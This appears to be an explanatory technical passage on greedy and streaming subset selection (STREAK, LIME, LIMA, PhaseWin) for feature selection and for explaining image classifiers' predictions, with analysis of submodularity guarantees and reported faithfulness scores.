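Elenberg and colleagues tested STREAK on logistic regression with a public data set about phishing websites, using 2,000 observations for training and 2,000 for testing. They coded the categorical variables as 68 features and added pairwise products, for a total of 4,692 features. The program created each product only when the stream reached it, so it never had to store the full table. The features arrived in random order, as the theorem requires, and the results are averages over 40 runs.

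The algorithm had two competitors. Random subset selection keeps the first k features. Local search also starts with the first k, but as each new feature arrives, it tries replacing each feature it holds with the new one and makes the best swap if the fit doesn't get worse. This takes up to k model fits per new feature.

With k set to 20, 40 and 80, random subsets did much worse than local search on both log-likelihood and test accuracy, and their results varied far more. STREAK was comparable to local search for most settings and usually took less time, especially for large k. With ε at 0.1, STREAK chose 80 features in about 70% of the time local search needed to choose 40, and with ε at 0.75, in about 5%. For k = 80, raising ε within the range 0.05 to 0.75 cut STREAK's running time by more than a factor of ten and barely changed the log-likelihood. In some cases STREAK fitted more regressions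 than local search and still finished sooner, because many of its regressions had only a few features, while nearly all of local search's had k.

These results are far better than a guarantee of a few percent would suggest, but they don't show how close STREAK came to the optimum, which is unknown here. The experiment also didn't include forward stepwise selection, so it doesn't show how much fit STREAK loses by reading the features only once.

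The theory may not give any guarantee for this data set either. The bound γ ≥ m/M covers logistic regression, but duplicate features, such as a weight recorded in both kilograms and pounds, reduce it to 0. The total of 4,692 features equals 68 + 68², which suggests that the stream contained each product twice, once in each order, and also the square of each feature, which duplicates the feature because its value is always 0 or 1. In that case at most 2,346 of the features were distinct, and the bound is 0 without a penalty on the coefficients, though the true γ may be well above 0.

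## Explaining an image classifier's predictions, from 2017 to 2026

Elenberg and colleagues also used STREAK to find which parts of a photograph lead a neural network to label it a daisy. The network computes the label from millions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers doesn't explain the result. The researchers treated the network as a black box, hiding parts of the picture and observing how the output changed.

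### LIME

The best-known method of this kind in 2017 was LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had published the year before. For a single picture, LIME approximates the network by a linear model small enough to read. It works in five steps:

1. Cut the picture into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels.
2. Make a large number of variants of the picture, each with a random selection of regions hidden.
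3. Run the network on every variant and record the probability it gives to the label.
4. Choose k regions. LIME can do this by forward stepwise selection, with the Lasso, or by fitting a regression on all regions and keeping the k largest coefficients.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded probability from which of the k regions are visible, giving more weight to variants close to the original picture.

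The coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.3 for one region means that showing that region raises the label's probability by about 0.3 on average across the variants.

### Searching for the regions directly

Elenberg and colleagues dropped the linear model. They defined f(S), for any set S of regions, as the network's likelihood of the label when given an image that shows only those regions. The explanation is the set of at most k regions with the highest f, and they used STREAK to search for it.

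They tested this on Inception V3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection and then retrained to distinguish five types of flower. Each picture had at most 30 regions, and k was 5. Averaged over 40 runs on eight example explanations, STREAK was about 10 times faster than LIME, mainly because LIME has to generate and classify its large set of random variants before it can fit anything.

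Elenberg and colleagues judged the quality of the explanations by eye. In four sample pictures of a rose, a sunflower and two daisies, STREAK selected the flower, while some versions of LIME also selected other parts of the picture. Four pictures are enough to show that the method can work, but too few to rank it against LIME. Their conference poster listed fairness and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) as future uses.

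STREAK is faster than LIME because it searches f directly, and plain greedy selection would be faster for the same reason. Streaming contributes little to the speed-up, since thirty regions fit easily in memory and none need to be discarded. Plain greedy selection of five regions takes 140 evaluations of the network. STREAK can take up to 240 with ε = 0.75 and about 2,070 with ε = 0.1, although some of these repeat sets that another run has already tried.

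The problem is small enough to solve exactly by trying all 174,437 sets of at most five regions. That would have taken days per picture in 2017, but hardware has improved. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran searches on the classifier ResNet-101 that took up to 1,660 evaluations and about five seconds per picture. At that rate, an exhaustive search would take about nine minutes and would show how close STREAK comes to the best five regions without relying on a theorem.

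### Why the guarantees don't reach the network

STREAK's guarantee requires a monotone function with γ above 0, but Elenberg and colleagues say that f is neither monotone nor submodular in general. For example, if a picture contains a rose next to a daisy, showing the rose can lower the likelihood of "daisy".

The bound γ ≥ m/M doesn't help either, because it applies to models whose coefficients are refit for each set of features. Here the network stays fixed, and f is its output when some regions are visible and the rest are hidden.

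γ can be 0 even when f is monotone. Suppose the network gives "daisy" a probability of 0.2 for a blank image, 0.2 for the petals alone, 0.2 for the yellow centre alone and 0.9 for both. Starting from the empty set, adding either region alone gains 0 and adding both gains 0.7, so the ratio that defines γ is 0. If no other region matters, STREAK fails completely, because it accepts only regions with a positive gain and so rejects both the petals and the centre, whichever arrives first.

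LIME would find this pair. If it hides each region with probability one half, both are visible in about a quarter of its variants. With equal weights on the variants, its regression gives each region a coefficient of about 0.35. The linear model can't represent that the regions work only together, but it does identify both. The random variants that make LIME slow also allow it to find regions that a one-at-a-time search misses.

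In an appendix, Elenberg and colleagues tried "LIME + Streak", which uses STREAK instead of LIME's own method to choose regions. STREAK then maximizes the fit of LIME's regression, which, like R², is monotone. The explanations looked similar to those from standard LIME, and sometimes better. For one picture, all the methods explained the most likely label, sunflower, about equally well. For the second most likely label, rose, Elenberg and colleagues thought that STREAK found the most rose-like parts.

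The theory does apply to this version. When regions are hidden independently and 1,000 variants are weighted equally, the 30 columns of the regression are almost uncorrelated, and the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is about 0.7. So γ is at least about 0.7, which guarantees that forward stepwise selection achieves about half of the best fit. For five regions, STREAK is guaranteed at least 14% of the best fit, the share that the best single region provides.

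Unlike the fast version, this one has a guarantee, but it takes about as long as ordinary LIME because it still has to classify all the variants. The guarantee concerns how well a linear model imitates the network on those variants, not how the network itself responds to the chosen regions. The example of the petals and centre shows that these can differ.

### Later methods and the claim of submodularity

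Later researchers kept the idea of searching for regions, and some made stronger theoretical claims for it than Elenberg and colleagues had. In 2024 Ruoyu Chen and colleagues presented choosing regions as a submodular problem. They have since developed that method into LIMA, the subject of *Less is More*. In the current version of the paper, which dates from July 2026 or later, they assume neither submodularity nor monotonicity. They note that some regions repeat each other's evidence, others help only in combination, and distracting ones can lower the score. They use experiments to justify the greedy search.

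LIMA ranks all the regions of a picture, 49 by default, instead of choosing five. Its score for a set has four parts:

- **Consistency** measures how closely the network's internal representation of the visible regions matches the label.
- **Collaboration** measures how poorly the rest of the picture matches the label once those regions are gone.
- **Confidence** is higher when the network's prediction is less uncertain.
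- **Effectiveness** rewards regions that differ from one another.

The weights are 20, 5, 0.05 and 0.01, so the first two parts dominate. To save time, LIMA builds the ranking from both ends. Each round, it fills the highest open rank with the best remaining region, then the lowest open rank with one of the eight weakest. This takes at most 1,660 network evaluations, compared with 2,500 for a plain greedy ranking.

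In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) replaced the confidence part of the 2024 score with a measure of how much the network's output varies when its weights are slightly disturbed. They still state that the score is monotone and submodular, and conclude that greedy selection reaches 1 − 1/e of the optimum. They offer no proof, and it is hard to see how there could be one for networks in general, because the score depends heavily on the network's response, which can behave as it does for the petals and the centre.

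Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, use a similar score but call their search "submodular-optimization-inspired" and claim no formal guarantee. They use the regions the search finds to train a network to rely on the same parts of a picture when the picture is flipped or rotated. On ImageNet, this raised one network's accuracy on transformed pictures by 0.55 percentage points.

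### A proof that the two-sided score is not submodular

In June 2026, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, proved that a common form of these scores can't be submodular except in a trivial case. Let U be the set of all regions and G(X) the network's response when only the regions in X are visible. The two-sided score is

F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X)

It rewards a set that produces the response by itself and whose removal destroys the response. The proof takes three steps.

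1. **The score has a symmetry.** Adding F(X) and F(U∖X) cancels everything except 2G(U). So F(U∖X) = C − F(X), where C = 2G(U) is the same for every X.
2. **Apply submodularity to complements.** An equivalent definition of submodularity is that F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A∪B) + F(A∩B) for all sets A and B. Use it on U∖A and U∖B, whose union is U∖(A∩B) and whose intersection is U∖(A∪B).
3. **Substitute.** Replacing each F(U∖X) by C − F(X) reverses the inequality, giving F(A) + F(B) ≤ F(A∪B) + F(A∩B).

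Both inequalities hold only if the two sides are equal. F is then additive, meaning that each region contributes a fixed amount whatever else is visible. One can therefore sort the regions by their individual scores instead of searching.

This rules out the classical guarantee of 1 − 1/e, but not weak submodularity. For example, with three regions, F could be 0 for the empty set, 0.3 for any one region, 0.7 for any two and 1 for all three. The symmetry holds, since 0 + 1 = 0.3 + 0.7. F isn't submodular, because the second region adds 0.4 after the first added only 0.3. But the smallest quotient is (0.3 + 0.3)/0.7, so γ = 6/7, and greedy selection achieves at least 57% of the optimum.

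The two-sided score also fixes the problem in the example of the petals and the centre. Removing either one from the full picture drops the response from 0.9 to 0.2, so adding either one alone to the set raises the score by 0.7, and the quotient for the pair is 1. The fix fails if three regions are all necessary. Once one of them is in the set, adding either of the others gains nothing, while adding both gains 0.7, so γ is 0 again. The two-sided score can therefore have a good γ or a γ of 0, depending on the network and the picture.

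The proof also requires the two terms to have equal weight. LIMA weights consistency four times as heavily as collaboration, and a score weighted this way can be submodular without being additive. For example, if G is 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for zero to three visible regions, then 4G(X) − G(U∖X) rises by 2.1, 1.5 and 0.9 as regions are revealed one at a time.

The 2017 score is one-sided, consisting only of G, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Gu and colleagues argue separately that G isn't submodular either, using a simple test. If a monotone function is submodular, the gains in a greedy search can never increase from one step to the next. They plotted the gains for two models that locate objects, each run on the same single picture. The gains mostly shrank for Grounding DINO, with some exceptions, but tended to grow for Florence-2, which suggests that regions of the picture often contribute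 to Florence-2's score only in combination.

PhaseWin is a faster version of greedy ranking. It scores all the remaining regions, takes the best one, and then works through the other high scorers in small batches before scoring everything again. Gu and colleagues prove a guarantee for it that approaches 1 − 1/e in favourable cases. They assume that regions fall into groups, and that the first region shown from a group adds much more than any later one.

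However, the symmetry conflicts with this assumption. Under the two-sided score, a region adds the same amount whether it is shown first or last, but the assumption requires it to add less when shown last if its group has another member. The assumption can therefore hold only if every group has just one region. In that case, the proved limit on PhaseWin's evaluations is quadratic in the number of regions, like that of plain greedy ranking, rather than linear. The case for PhaseWin, like that for LIMA, therefore has to rest on measurements.

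### Measured faithfulness and cost

Unlike the 2017 paper, these later papers report numerical tests of faithfulness, which is how well a ranking of regions matches their actual influence on the network. The insertion score is the average probability of the label as one adds regions to a blank image in ranked order. A high score means the top regions soon restore the prediction. The deletion score is the average probability as one removes regions from the full image in the same order, and a low score is better.

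The table gives results for CLIP ViT-L, a model trained on captioned images, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly. RISE is an older method that averages the network's responses to random masks.

| Test | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Evaluations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseWin paper, 50 regions | RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |
| | Plain greedy | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
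| | PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |
| LIMA paper, 49 regions | RISE | 0.535 | 0.162 | 500 |
| | LIMA | 0.744 | 0.093 | 1,660 |

The two tests use different settings, as the scores for RISE show, so LIMA and PhaseWin can't be compared directly. Within each test, searching for regions clearly beats random masks. Chen and colleagues also compared LIMA with LIME on a bird classifier, where LIMA had an insertion score of 0.775 and LIME 0.681.

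Both shortcuts make the explanations somewhat less faithful. Across nine ImageNet tests, PhaseWin kept 93% of plain greedy's insertion score with 55% of the evaluations. On the model ImageBind, LIMA cut the time per picture from 32 to 20 seconds, but the insertion score fell from 0.810 to 0.746. PhaseWin saved much less on Florence-2, only 14% of the evaluations in one test, which fits the finding that image regions tend to affect that model's predictions in combination.

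Insertion and deletion scores favour search methods, because a greedy search on the two-sided score optimizes almost the same quantities. The advantage can disappear on a different measure, such as μFidelity, which is the correlation between the importance a method gives to regions and the drop in the network's output when they are hidden. On ResNet-101, LIMA had a μFidelity of 0.420, below the 0.456 of a simple gradient map that needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, although LIMA led on insertion by 0.654 to 0.261. Chen and colleagues caution that μFidelity may not fully capture the quality of an explanation, because a network's output needn't be a linear combination of its inputs.

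A search can also find support for a label that the network didn't choose. On pictures that CLIP had misclassified, LIMA searched for regions that favour the correct label. When shown only those regions, which covered at most a quarter of each picture, CLIP gave the correct label an average probability of 0.57. This is useful for diagnosing errors, but a high f(S) doesn't by itself explain the network's decision about the whole picture. Chen and colleagues describe such regions as counterfactual evidence, not as identified causes of the error.

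Masking also leaves a few regions on a blank background, which looks unlike the photographs a network learned from, so the network's output may partly reflect the image's odd appearance. LIMA's confidence part is meant to steer the search away from such images, but its weight is tiny, and removing it changed the insertion score by less than 0.003.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a rival method correctly located a clownfish, but the model LanguageBind didn't respond to the fish when those regions were revealed. LIMA chose the fish together with some of its surroundings, and the model recognized it. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model processes the picture differently from a person. But the model may rely on the fish in the full photograph and fail only on the cut-out. Insertion and deletion scores can't separate these explanations, because both scores are computed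 from masked images. Retraining the model on masked images and repeating the test would be one way to find out.
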